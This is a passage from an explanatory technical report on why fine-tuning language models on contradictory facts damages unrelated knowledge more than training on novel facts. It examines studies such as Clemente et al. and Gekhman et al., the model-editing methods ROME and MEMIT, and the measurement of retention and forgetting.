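# Why contradictory updates do more damage than consistent ones when fine-tuning large language models

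## What a contradictory update is and how its damage is measured

A large language model answers factual questions using information stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Training data contain mistakes and the world changes, so developers sometimes need to change a finished model's answers. They often do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of texts. Fine-tuning on a new statement can make the model give wrong answers to other questions it used to get right, and the amount of damage may depend on whether the statement conflicts with information already stored in the weights. Training on a statement that conflicts is a contradictory update (some papers say "dissonant" or "conflicting"), and training on one that doesn't is a consistent update.

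### One fact and three updates

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one); it doesn't contain a table of such triples. After "The capital of France is", a model that has learned the fact might assign 0.98 to "Paris", 0.001 to "Lyon" and spread the rest across other tokens.

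Training nudges the weights so that the token which actually comes next in the training text gets more probability. The usual objective is cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token:

$$L = -\ln p(\text{correct token})$$

"Correct" means only "present in the training text", so if the text is "The capital of France is Lyon", then "Lyon" is the correct token. Each training step computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

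Here are three possible updates, with invented probabilities and with each place name counted as one token.

| Update | Training sentence | Probability of the last word beforehand | Loss | Rest of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The capital of France is Paris | 0.98 | 0.02 | scattered |
| Novel | Orla Vintresk was born in Lyon | 0.001 | 6.9 | spread thinly over many places |
| Contradictory | The capital of France is Lyon | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.98 on "Paris" |

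Consistent updates cover both familiar facts, which the model already gets right, and novel facts, for which it has no answer, such as facts about an invented person.

The model computes a raw score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is $p - 1$ for the correct token and $p$ for every other token. For the familiar sentence that gives −0.02 for "Paris" and 0.02 shared among everything else. The gradient is near zero, the weights hardly move, and so a familiar fact costs little. (Common optimizers rescale gradients before each step, which makes a small change likely rather than certain.)

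The novel and the contradictory sentence have the same loss, and training on either pushes up the probability of "Lyon" equally hard. The added probability comes in small amounts from many candidates in the novel case, but almost entirely from "Paris" in the contradictory case. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, is high before the novel answer and low before the contradictory one. A confident conflict is a training token to which the model gives low probability while being confident of another token.

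A finding that consistent updates do little harm is much less informative if the model already knew the facts, because little harm is then almost guaranteed. The more useful comparison is between contradictory and novel facts.

Whether a statement is contradictory depends on both the statement and what the model already encodes, so an experimenter has to query the model first. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also separates contradictory updates from novel ones, calling an update a "modification" if it changes a fact the model already encodes and an "injection" if it adds one the model does not. Models often encode nothing about obscure entities, as Cohen and colleagues point out, so someone who swaps the answers in a list of obscure true facts without checking will mislabel many novel updates as contradictory. Contradiction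 also depends on whether the relation allows more than one answer. A second capital for France conflicts with the first, but a newly reported sibling can be added to a person's list of siblings without conflict.

Some statements are hard to classify as either novel or contradictory. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". The models had no prior knowledge of zorvathine, but the sentence contradicts the general rule that metals melt when heated. Most of the invented facts in that experiment conflict with world knowledge, so the results are not clean evidence about novel facts.

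### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. That takes a lot of memory, and many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it, so that the output of a layer for an input $x$ becomes

$$y = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ have about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so adding $BA$ has no effect before training. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and keep a single matrix of the original size.

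LoRA keeps the old weights as they were and limits the form of the update, but it does not protect any particular fact the model learned earlier. The term $BAx$ enters the calculation for every input, including questions that have nothing to do with France, so training on the Lyon sentence can change any answer whose internal representation the new matrices do not map to zero.

### False, outdated and prompt-only contradictions

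A researcher may train a model on a false statement in place of a true one. The Lyon example comes from *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the object of a verified fact with a plausible alternative. Cohen and colleagues also build "fake" facts, taking the replacement from other triples with the same relation, so that one city replaces another.

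A developer may instead train a model to replace an outdated statement with a true one. A model whose training data ended while Lionel Messi played for Paris Saint-Germain has the wrong club for him after his move to Inter Miami. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the next token, not on whether the statement is true, so correcting the club is a contradictory update, as is corrupting the capital.

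Real changes and false substitutions may still differ in their effects. A real change tends to come with other changes that are consistent with it. When Messi changed clubs, for example, his league and country of residence changed too. If only the capital of France is replaced with a false one, related facts still imply that it is Paris. False substitutions are convenient for experiments because researchers can produce them in bulk, but applying the results to real corrections assumes that these cause similar damage.

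A contradiction can also appear only in the prompt, as when a user writes that France has moved its capital to Lyon and then asks where its parliament sits. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from conflict among documents in the prompt and from inconsistency within the model's own knowledge. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a prevalent cause of context-memory conflict, so the news about Messi could reach a model through its prompt as well as through training. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model returns to its old behavior once the sentence is removed. O'Neill and colleagues use prompting as a control. With the fact in its prompt, the unmodified model answered 91% of their questions acceptably, compared with 4% without it. These conflicts do no lasting damage and are outside the scope of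 this report.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes inconsistency inside a model as giving different responses to similar inputs, mainly because the model's training data conflict. A contradictory update that only partly succeeds could leave a model in this state, answering "Lyon" to one wording of a question and "Paris" to another.

### Four measures of damage

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as the severe damage that training on new data can do to knowledge and skills a neural network acquired earlier. McCloskey and Cohen described this phenomenon in 1989 as catastrophic interference.

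The basic quantity is retention, the share of earlier facts or skills that the model still gets right after an update. For facts, the count should run only over those the model answered correctly beforehand, or ignorance would pass for forgetting. Zhang and colleagues report the complement, which they call the flip rate. If a model answered $C$ facts correctly before the update and gets $F$ of them wrong afterwards, then

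$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{F}{C}, \qquad \text{retention} = 1 - \frac{F}{C}$$

They ask each question in exactly the same words before and after, so that a change of wording cannot look like a lost fact.

Studies apply this arithmetic to different material, and much of the apparent disagreement between them may start there.

**Unrelated facts** share no subject, object or logical link with the update. After the Lyon update, for example, a test could cover the chemical symbol for tungsten. Losses here are the most troubling because nobody reading the update would think to check for them. Detecting them also requires a large test set. Zhang and colleagues use 50 unrelated questions to check for general collapse, but each answer is worth two percentage points, so the set can reveal a collapse but will easily miss a gradual loss.

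**Connected facts** are linked to the updated fact through a shared entity or a chain of shared entities. Zhang and colleagues follow these chains for up to five steps and sample up to 30 facts at each distance. Connected facts are hard to score because some of them should change. In the Messi case, Cohen and colleagues want the edited model to revise the league and the country of residence. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, they want the model's answer about who his mother is to stay the same. A flip rate measured against the original answers would count as damage even the changes that the update logically requires.

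Older tests from model editing also belong under this heading, though they use different terms. Model editing changes a chosen fact by computing a change to selected weights, as in the well-known method ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The same paper presents CounterFact, a test set with ten "neighborhood prompts" for each edit. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the edited fact is that Paris is located in France, and the neighbouring subject is Marseille, which is also in France. Because the two facts share an object, these prompts test connected facts. Editing papers often treat success on them as proof that unrelated facts survived, but a good score doesn't show whether a fact about tungsten did. The prompts don't cover every connected fact either. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) adds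 a separate score for other attributes of the edited subject, and finds that even one edit can do significant damage when that subject appears in the context.

**Facts written earlier** are those that previous rounds of fine-tuning put into the model. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into a model one after another, then tested the first nineteen. This comes closest to what happens to a model that receives regular corrections. But the model learned these facts from a handful of training examples, so it may lose them more easily than something it saw thousands of times in its original training. Scores also depend on the grading. O'Neill and colleagues graded answers strictly, accepting only the exact conclusion requested, and leniently, accepting any answer that contained the relevant fact. When they had trained the model by repeating one statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage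 points higher.

**General benchmark scores** come from standard tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. They detect lost skills well and allow comparison across studies. They are less sensitive to lost facts, since a model can lose many that the tests don't cover. A score can also fall because the model has stopped giving answers in the expected format.

All four measures can mislead because they depend on when in training they are taken. Palit and colleagues show a case in which recall of old facts collapses early in fine-tuning, then partly returns while training continues on the new facts alone. We therefore can't tell from a single accuracy measurement whether the model has lost the knowledge or just can't retrieve it.

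An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose that before the Lyon update a model correctly answers 1,000 unrelated questions and 200 questions connected to France or Paris, and scores 71.0% on a general benchmark. After the update, it still answers 980 of the unrelated questions correctly but only 90 of the connected ones, and its benchmark score is 70.6%. One team could accurately report 98% retention on the unrelated questions and call the update safe, while another could accurately report 45% retention on the connected questions and call it destructive.

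### The claim in two halves

The claim examined here is that contradictory updates damage a model's knowledge broadly, while consistent updates mostly do not. The strongest version of the claim is that as few as 10 to 100 contradictory facts can destroy up to 80% of a model's unrelated knowledge.

Either half of the claim can be wrong on its own. If contradictory updates harm only connected facts, "broadly" is wrong, however large the harm. If novel facts also cause heavy forgetting, the damage may be widespread in both cases, with no asymmetry to explain. Palit and colleagues find that training on new facts alone can lower recall of old ones, so the claim needs the qualifier "mostly".

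To compare the two kinds of update fairly, researchers need to start from the same model and use the same number of facts and the same training method for each. They also need to check that the model learned both sets. Without this check, a consistent update could look harmless just because the model never learned it. Zhang and colleagues count an update as successful only if the new object scores highest among the candidate answers.

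## Direct comparison of contradictory and new facts

The most direct evidence for the asymmetry comes from *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi et al., 2025). The researchers taught language models a set of facts, then trained them on either new facts or contradictions, and counted how many of the original facts the models still got right. The smallest model got about 93% of the original facts right after training on 1,000 new facts, but 18% after training on 1,000 contradictions.

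The same pattern appeared in all three models the researchers tried, but the contradictory runs involved more training than the others. Their most striking claim is that 10 to 100 contradictions are enough to do severe damage, but they report no matching test with 10 to 100 new facts.

### How the experiment worked

The facts came from CounterFact, the model-editing test set. The version that Clemente and colleagues used has about 17,000 simple statements, each with a false alternative. For example, the true statement about the French actress Danielle Darrieux gives her mother tongue as French, and the alternative gives another language.

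The training experiments used GPT-2-small (about 124 million weights), GPT-2-xl (about 1.5 billion) and GPT-J-6B (about 6 billion). The GPT-2 models date from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and all three are old and small by current standards. Most of the exact figures are for GPT-2-small.

| Stage | Runs with new facts | Runs with contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train on 2,000 old facts | Train on 2,000 old facts |
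| 2 | Train on 1,000 new facts | Train on 1,000 new facts |
| 3 | (no third stage) | Train on 1,000 statements that contradict the new facts |
| Test | The 2,000 old facts | The 2,000 old facts |

The statements in stage 3 contradict the facts from stage 2 and do not involve the 2,000 old facts. If the model could replace one answer with another without side effects, it would still answer correctly about all the old facts at the end. The results are averages over five runs, each with a different selection of facts.

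After full fine-tuning, GPT-2-small's accuracy on the old facts was about 93% when it had trained on new facts and 18.2% when it had trained on contradictory ones. The standard deviation of the 18.2% figure was only 0.7 percentage points, so luck in the selection of facts can't explain the difference. Accuracy on the old facts seems to have started close to 100%, since some gentler forms of training kept it above 98%, so these figures are roughly the share of old facts the model retained.

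The model learned the contradictory facts. It reproduced 99% of them in the wording used for training, but only 44% when the researchers paraphrased the question.

The larger models followed the same pattern under both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but their result for new facts is less informative. GPT-2-xl has far more capacity than GPT-2-small, so 2,000 facts make up a much smaller share of its knowledge, and an update could destroy a lot of other knowledge without affecting any of them. Clemente and colleagues call GPT-2-xl's better retention "deceptive" for this reason.

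The researchers had fine-tuned the model on the old facts shortly before the update, so the test measures how well the model retains those facts, not knowledge from its original training. Some of the old facts may also be more closely related to the update than the researchers suggest. CounterFact has many statements about native languages, religions, musical instruments and places. If one old fact gives a person's mother tongue as French, and a contradiction changes someone else's from French to English, the two statements are connected by their shared object, French. With 3,000 facts from the same source, there are probably many such pairs.

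The same overlap exists between the old facts and the new ones, so it can't explain the gap by itself. But the 18% doesn't measure how many very different facts, such as the chemical symbol for tungsten, the model would have lost.

### Restricting the update to chosen neurons

Contradictory training might do damage by overwriting the parts of the network that hold the old facts. In that case, confining the update to little-used parts should protect those facts. Clemente and colleagues tested this by letting only some of the model's neurons change.

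GPT-2 is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The researchers treat each output of the main weight matrices in these layers as a neuron, which gives GPT-2-small about 83,000 of them. During the earlier training they added up the size of the gradient at every neuron, as a record of how heavily that training had used it. Then, before each step of the update, they set the gradient to zero for every neuron outside a chosen group, so that only the weights belonging to that group could move. They compared these groups:

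- Plastic neurons had the smallest gradient totals in earlier training.
- Stubborn neurons had the largest totals.
- Candidate neurons had the largest gradients for the incoming facts. The researchers found them by computing gradients on those facts once, without changing any weights.
- Specific neurons were the highest-ranked candidates left after removing the stubborn neurons.
- Random neurons served as a control.

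With new facts, the choice of which neurons to update made a modest difference to retention. Updating plastic neurons kept accuracy on the old facts above 98%, even when 20,000 neurons could change, compared with about 93% for full fine-tuning. Updating random neurons worked about as well, while updating candidate or stubborn neurons reduced accuracy on the old facts slightly more.

Plastic neurons were poor at learning, though. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on 10,000 facts to find its most active neurons, then taught different facts to a fresh copy. The copy learned nearly all the facts when only 8,000 of the active neurons could change, but about 40% when only 8,000 underused neurons could change.

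Contradictions gave very different results. Each cell below shows the percentage of old facts that GPT-2-small still got right, followed by the percentage of contradictions it learned. The last two rows are for the editing methods ROME and MEMIT.

| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 11 / 100 | 24 / 100 | 18 / 99 |
| 8,000 candidate neurons | 60 / 99 | 54 / 97 | 20 / 100 |
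| 8,000 specific neurons | 64 / 96 | 53 / 76 | 24 / 99 |
| 8,000 stubborn neurons | 62 / 97 | 53 / 94 | 20 / 100 |
| 8,000 random neurons | 83 / 38 | 51 / 19 | 19 / 66 |
| 8,000 plastic neurons | 91 / 2 | 43 / 6 | 22 / 28 |
| 20,000 plastic neurons | 74 / 75 | 32 / 59 | 8 / 100 |
| ROME | 89 / 24 | 43 / 30 | 15 / 16 |
| MEMIT | 96 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 61 / 20 |

After learning 1,000 contradictions, the model kept less than a quarter of the old facts under every kind of fine-tuning in the table. The contrast with learning new facts was greatest when the researchers let only the 20,000 plastic neurons change, about a quarter of the network. The model then kept over 98% of the old facts after learning new ones, but 8% after learning contradictions.

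This is good evidence that the damage doesn't depend mainly on where the update goes. The gradient record covers only the researchers' own fine-tuning, so a "plastic" neuron may still be essential to something the model learned in its original training. But if that explained the damage, new facts put into the same kind of neuron should also have caused heavy damage, and they didn't.

Restricting the update did help when there were few contradictions. With ten, 8,000 candidate neurons were enough for the model to learn nearly all of them and keep 60% of the old facts, compared with 11% under full fine-tuning. Losing the other 40% is still a heavy loss from training on ten sentences.

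### Damage without learning

In several runs, the model lost old facts while learning few of the contradictions. When Clemente and colleagues trained 8,000 plastic neurons on 100 contradictions, the model learned 6% of them and kept 43% of the old facts. With 1,000 contradictions and only 2,000 to 20,000 trainable neurons, GPT-2-xl also largely failed to learn the contradictions and lost much of its old knowledge. Models trained with LoRA also learned the contradictions poorly and forgot much of what they knew.

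So a contradictory update can damage the model even if the model doesn't store the new answer. A developer who finds that a correction failed can't assume the model is otherwise unchanged.

Failing to learn a statement may even add to the damage. As a model learns a statement, the probability it assigns to the training token rises towards 1 and the weight updates shrink. If the model can't learn it, that probability stays near zero and each pass through the data changes the weights almost as much as the one before.

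That can't be the full explanation, because a model can also fail to learn new facts. In the separate test, a model with 8,000 underused neurons learned only about 40% of its new facts, so it must have had a high loss on many of the rest. Yet in the main experiment, updating plastic neurons with new facts left over 98% of the old ones intact. With 1,000 contradictions and 8,000 plastic neurons, the model learned 28% of the contradictions and kept 22% of the old facts. The comparison is rough, since the 40% comes from a fresh model with a different selection of neurons, but it suggests that a persistently high loss does much more harm when the model already has a different answer.

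Some failed updates did little harm. With 4,000 plastic neurons, GPT-2-small learned none of 100 contradictory facts but kept 76% of the old ones. With ten contradictory facts, it kept 97%. The damage therefore depends on how much of the network can change and how many contradictions there are, as well as on contradiction itself.

### What else differed between the runs

Clemente and colleagues came fairly close to a matched comparison, but their contradictory runs had an extra training stage. Before the test, the model in those runs trained on 1,000 new facts and then on 1,000 contradictions, while the other model trained only on the new facts. Full fine-tuning also needed twice as many epochs (passes through the data) to learn contradictions as to learn new facts.

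A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Count the training on the new facts as one unit. The contradictory runs then had about three units between stage 1 and the test, one for the new facts and two for the contradictions. If every unit preserves 93% of the old facts that remain, the expected retention is

$$0.93^3 \approx 0.80$$

The measured figure was 0.18. If each unit of training left 93% of the previous figure, reaching 0.18 would take about 24 units. This is only an estimate, since forgetting may not happen at a steady rate, but the extra training would have to be far more destructive than the first round to explain the result.

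The LoRA runs avoid the doubling of epochs, because the researchers used the same fixed settings for new facts and contradictions. The model learned the contradictions less well, as one would expect, but its recall of the old facts still got worse. These runs also had the extra stage, which the researchers could have controlled for with a third stage of another 1,000 new facts, trained for just as long.

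A harder problem is that the researchers contradicted facts the model had only just memorized. Training until a model gets a fact right every time can push the probability of the answer very close to 1, so the later update contradicts an answer the model gives with extremely high confidence. A model may assign lower probability to many facts from its original training, especially obscure ones, and these could be easier to correct. But well-known facts may have appeared in its training data thousands of times in different contexts, and it's unclear whether the effects of contradicting them would spread in the same way.

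The recent memorization may also explain why the old facts were so vulnerable. Every statement in stage 3 rewards the model for moving away from an answer it memorized in stage 2, so it could reduce its loss on all 1,000 statements at once by suppressing recently memorized answers in general. That would also suppress the 2,000 old facts, which were memorized recently too. This would be a real effect of contradiction, because suppressing those answers wouldn't help the model learn new facts. But it would affect knowledge from the original training much less. The experiment can't rule out this explanation because it tracks only facts that the researchers added.

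A less serious possible weakness is that a model might have already known some of the new facts, since they came from a collection of mostly true statements, and training on familiar facts does almost no damage. For a separate test of whether a classifier can recognize contradictions in advance, Clemente and colleagues searched CounterFact for statements that GPT-2-small already knew, and found only 600. A random sample of 1,000 from the 17,000 statements would include about 35 of these, too few to change the 93% much. The number would probably be higher for the larger models.

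Errors could also go in the opposite direction, because GPT-2-small may have had a confident wrong answer to some of the questions, which the true statement then contradicted. Any such cases would have made the new-fact runs more destructive and narrowed the gap.

The asymmetry in this experiment therefore looks real, and too large for the extra training to explain. It's less certain that the asymmetry would be as large for facts a model learned in its original training. EURECOM's catalogue lists the paper by Clemente and colleagues as a February 2025 preprint and names no journal or conference, so the paper may not have been peer reviewed.

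### The claim about 10 to 100 facts

In the February 2025 version, Clemente and colleagues write that changing just 10 to 100 facts can bring accuracy on unrelated knowledge below 60%. In the abstract of the June 2025 revision, they make the stronger claim that so few contradictions can destroy up to 80% of unrelated knowledge. The February results for full fine-tuning are in a similar range. The model lost roughly 76% of the old facts after 100 contradictions and 89% after ten.

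In full fine-tuning, ten contradictions did more damage than 100 or 1,000. This is odd, because if each contradiction does some harm, more of them should do more harm. Damage did increase with the number of contradictions when the researchers restricted training to 8,000 candidate neurons, and retention fell from 60% with ten contradictions to 54% with 100 and 20% with 1,000. Clemente and colleagues say that fewer contradictions cause less severe damage, but this doesn't hold for full fine-tuning.

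The most likely explanation is overtraining. The researchers chose their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by checking how well a model could learn 10,000 facts. For GPT-2-small they chose 0.0005, 50 times the highest rate they tried for GPT-2-xl. Small models usually tolerate larger steps, so this rate may have been reasonable for thousands of varied sentences. But ten sentences have so little variety that nothing in the data penalizes changes that fit those ten and make the model's other answers worse.

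With ten facts, the standard deviation for full fine-tuning was about 8 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 100 contradictions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

If overtraining is the cause, ten new facts might do about as much damage as ten contradictions. The paper reports the effect of new facts only for batches of 1,000, so its results for 10 and 100 contradictions can't be compared with results for equally small batches of new facts. The 93% from the larger batch doesn't fill this gap, because training on 1,000 varied sentences may prevent the kind of collapse that training on ten can cause.

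The results for 1,000 contradictions are therefore better evidence about the effect of contradiction than the more dramatic results for ten. The small batches show that fine-tuning GPT-2-small badly on ten sentences can wreck it, but it isn't clear how much of the damage is due to the sentences' content.

### ROME, MEMIT and long sequences of edits

Researchers had already seen models collapse after repeated changes to their facts, mostly in work on model editing. This happened even with methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which were meant to avoid the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

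ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one feed-forward layer as a kind of lookup table. An internal vector $k_*$ stands for the subject, such as France, and the product $Wk_*$ carries information about it to the later layers. To choose the layer, ROME's developers scrambled the subject in the model's input and looked for the internal states which, when restored, brought back the right answer. They then computed a vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and changed the matrix to

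$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how such vectors vary over ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit does what it should for France. For a different subject with vector $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is small when the two subjects have little in common, but rarely zero. One edit may therefore do almost no harm to an unrelated fact, but the small errors from hundreds of edits can add up.

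MEMIT computes many edits together and spreads them over several layers. According to *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong forum post, ROME could handle only about ten edits before performance degraded, while MEMIT could make thousands.

Clemente and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on their own set of contradictory facts. ROME kept 89% of the old facts after 10 edits, 43% after 100 and 15% after 1,000, and it never inserted more than 30% of the contradictions. After 10 and 100 edits, MEMIT had inserted essentially none of the contradictions, though retention was very high. After 1,000 edits, it had inserted 20% of them and kept 61% of the old facts. A method designed for thousands of edits should manage ten, so MEMIT's settings may have been wrong for this model. If so, we can learn little about contradiction from the MEMIT results.

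*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that models given successive ROME or MEMIT edits lost earlier edits and general skills gradually at first, then deteriorated abruptly. In *Reasons and Solutions for the Decline in Model Performance after Editing*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause. According to Clemente and colleagues' summary, the decline was associated with the complexity of the edited facts and with growth in the L1 norm of the edited layers (the sum of the absolute values of their weights). Huang and colleagues also developed a method that limits this growth, which let them make more edits before the model declined.

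The edits in these experiments typically replace an existing answer with a false one, and Clemente and colleagues point out that most editing methods are contradictory by design. An experiment in which every edit contradicts something can't show that contradictions are more destructive than consistent edits, because it has no consistent edits for comparison. A model that fails after 1,000 contradictory edits might have failed just as badly after 1,000 novel ones.

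ROME's formula gives some reason to expect that adding new facts would do harm too. The size of each weight change depends on $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the layer's target output and its current output. That difference may well be larger when the model strongly favors a conflicting answer, but it isn't zero for an invented person about whom the model knows nothing. Small errors in other facts would therefore accumulate over repeated edits in both cases, and the weights could also grow in both. Only a matched comparison of novel and contradictory edits could separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of editing itself.

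## Whether adding new facts is harmless

In the comparison by Clemente and colleagues, GPT-2-small kept about 93% of its old facts after learning 1,000 new ones, but other researchers have measured much heavier losses. In one experiment, a model memorized about 6,000 facts it hadn't known, then gave wrong answers on 44% of the facts it had known best, even though the two sets had no subject or object in common.

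New facts aren't harmless in general, but they do little damage when training stops early, when familiar facts make up most of the training data, or when the new subjects look unlike anything the model already knows. It's harder to tell how much of the remaining damage is unrelated to contradiction, because a model can have a confident wrong guess about something it has never seen, and the new fact would contradict that guess.

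### The cost of memorizing unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions with one correct answer. To find out which answers the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different prompts, each of which began with four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, 170 answers in all. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

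- **HighlyKnown:** the top answer was right with every prompt.
- **MaybeKnown:** the top answer was right with some prompts.
- **WeaklyKnown:** the top answer was never right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- **Unknown:** all 170 answers were wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model, each on 6,142 facts from a single category, and another copy on a natural mixture, about a third of which was Unknown. The table gives the percentage of HighlyKnown test facts that each copy got right. The early measurement comes from the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. By epoch 50, the model had memorized all its training facts.

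| Training facts | Early | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and at the early measurement it had learned most of the known facts in its training data but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown facts from a mixed training set barely changed accuracy at that stage but clearly improved it after 50 epochs. Including Unknown facts in the data therefore seems to do little harm until the model learns them.

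Gekhman and colleagues estimated the size of the effect with a linear regression on results from many epochs and mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training facts that the model has learned so far. Accuracy starts low because it is a percentage of all test questions, including those the model could never answer. A model that learned a training set of only Unknown facts would score about 29%, compared with 44% for one that learned only known facts.

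The damage also extended to relations that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The effect was weaker on these relations. Across seven of them, the coefficient for Unknown facts was −3.0, compared with −8.3 for relations in the training data.

In another run, the researchers changed the answer to every Unknown question to "I don't know". With the real answers in a half-known, half-Unknown training set, overall accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early measurement to 38.8% after 50 epochs. At both points, the model trained with "I don't know" was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered. It answered slightly fewer questions at the later point, so the share of all questions it got right fell from about 36% to 34%. Most of the harm from long training seems to depend on the model having to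 memorize new answers, though refusing so many questions is also a drawback.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only PaLM 2-S, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Kaplan and colleagues trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 93% accuracy on HighlyKnown facts outside the training data, then lost about 15 percentage points as it learned the Unknown facts. When the training data had no Unknown facts, it finished at 96%.

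This loss is much larger than the 2.5 points PaLM 2-S lost on the natural mixture. Kaplan and colleagues used a higher proportion of Unknown facts and a learning rate five times as high, and either could explain some of the difference. There's probably no single figure for the loss that new facts cause.

They also tried fine-tuning only the attention layers. The model learned 1% of the Unknown facts and still got 93% of the other HighlyKnown facts right. This fits the results of Clemente and colleagues, in which failing to learn new facts seemed to do much less harm than failing to learn contradictory ones.

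### Improbable facts and wrong guesses

One of the Unknown questions was "Where is Benedict located?", and the correct answer was Hubbard County. PaLM 2-S's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Hubbard County never came up in 170 attempts, so it was improbable, but the model had no settled answer for it to contradict. "The Eiffel Tower is in Hubbard County" might begin with an equally low probability, but it would contradict a very confident answer, Paris.

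The Unknown category doesn't separate these cases. If PaLM 2-S had answered "Louisiana" all 170 times, the fact about Benedict would still have counted as Unknown, and training on it would have been a contradictory update. Some of the 6,142 Unknown facts were probably like this, so we can't attribute the whole fall to 55.8% to novelty. Measuring the entropy of the model's answers would help separate the two kinds.

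Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up facts because giving a real person a false birthplace, such as London for Barack Obama, might change something the model already knew. Using real facts avoids deliberate contradictions of this kind, but those facts can still conflict with the model's existing mistakes.

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current location. No fact about one person implied anything about another. The researchers filled in sentence templates with these details and kept some templates for testing, so that the model had to recall a fact in a wording it hadn't seen for that person.

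When the model was then fine-tuned on new people, its recall of the original 64,000 collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With more training, the model began to learn about them, and it never lost all its knowledge of the original people.

Rehearsal, which meant mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, helped the model recover more of what it had lost and improved its final recall of those people, but it did not prevent a sharp early drop.

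The new biographies did not contradict the old ones, but they did conflict with the model's predictions. Zucchet and colleagues compared the model's loss on people it had never seen with the loss of an ideal model that uses only how common each attribute value is. Suppose there are 100 equally common universities. The ideal model would give each a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. A model that gives one wrong university a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the others has a loss of 6.9. The trained model had a higher loss than the ideal one, which means it was too confident in wrong answers about people it had never seen, although it was less confident about them than about people in its training data.

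Zucchet and colleagues think this overconfidence slows learning, because the model needs many steps to correct it and loses old knowledge in the meantime. If they're right, training on facts about a new person begins as a mild form of contradictory update, and some of the damage that seems to come from the facts being new comes from overturning the model's guesses.

Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They trained a model on 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 appeared more often than the rest. The model got about half of the less common people's attributes right. Further training on these people raised that to nearly 70% without the rapid collapse, even though the model had been wrong about many of the facts. It may already have given the right answers some probability, which would have made them easier to learn. But the result shows that a model can correct many wrong answers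 without a collapse, at least when it has seen the names and facts before.

### New subjects that resemble old ones

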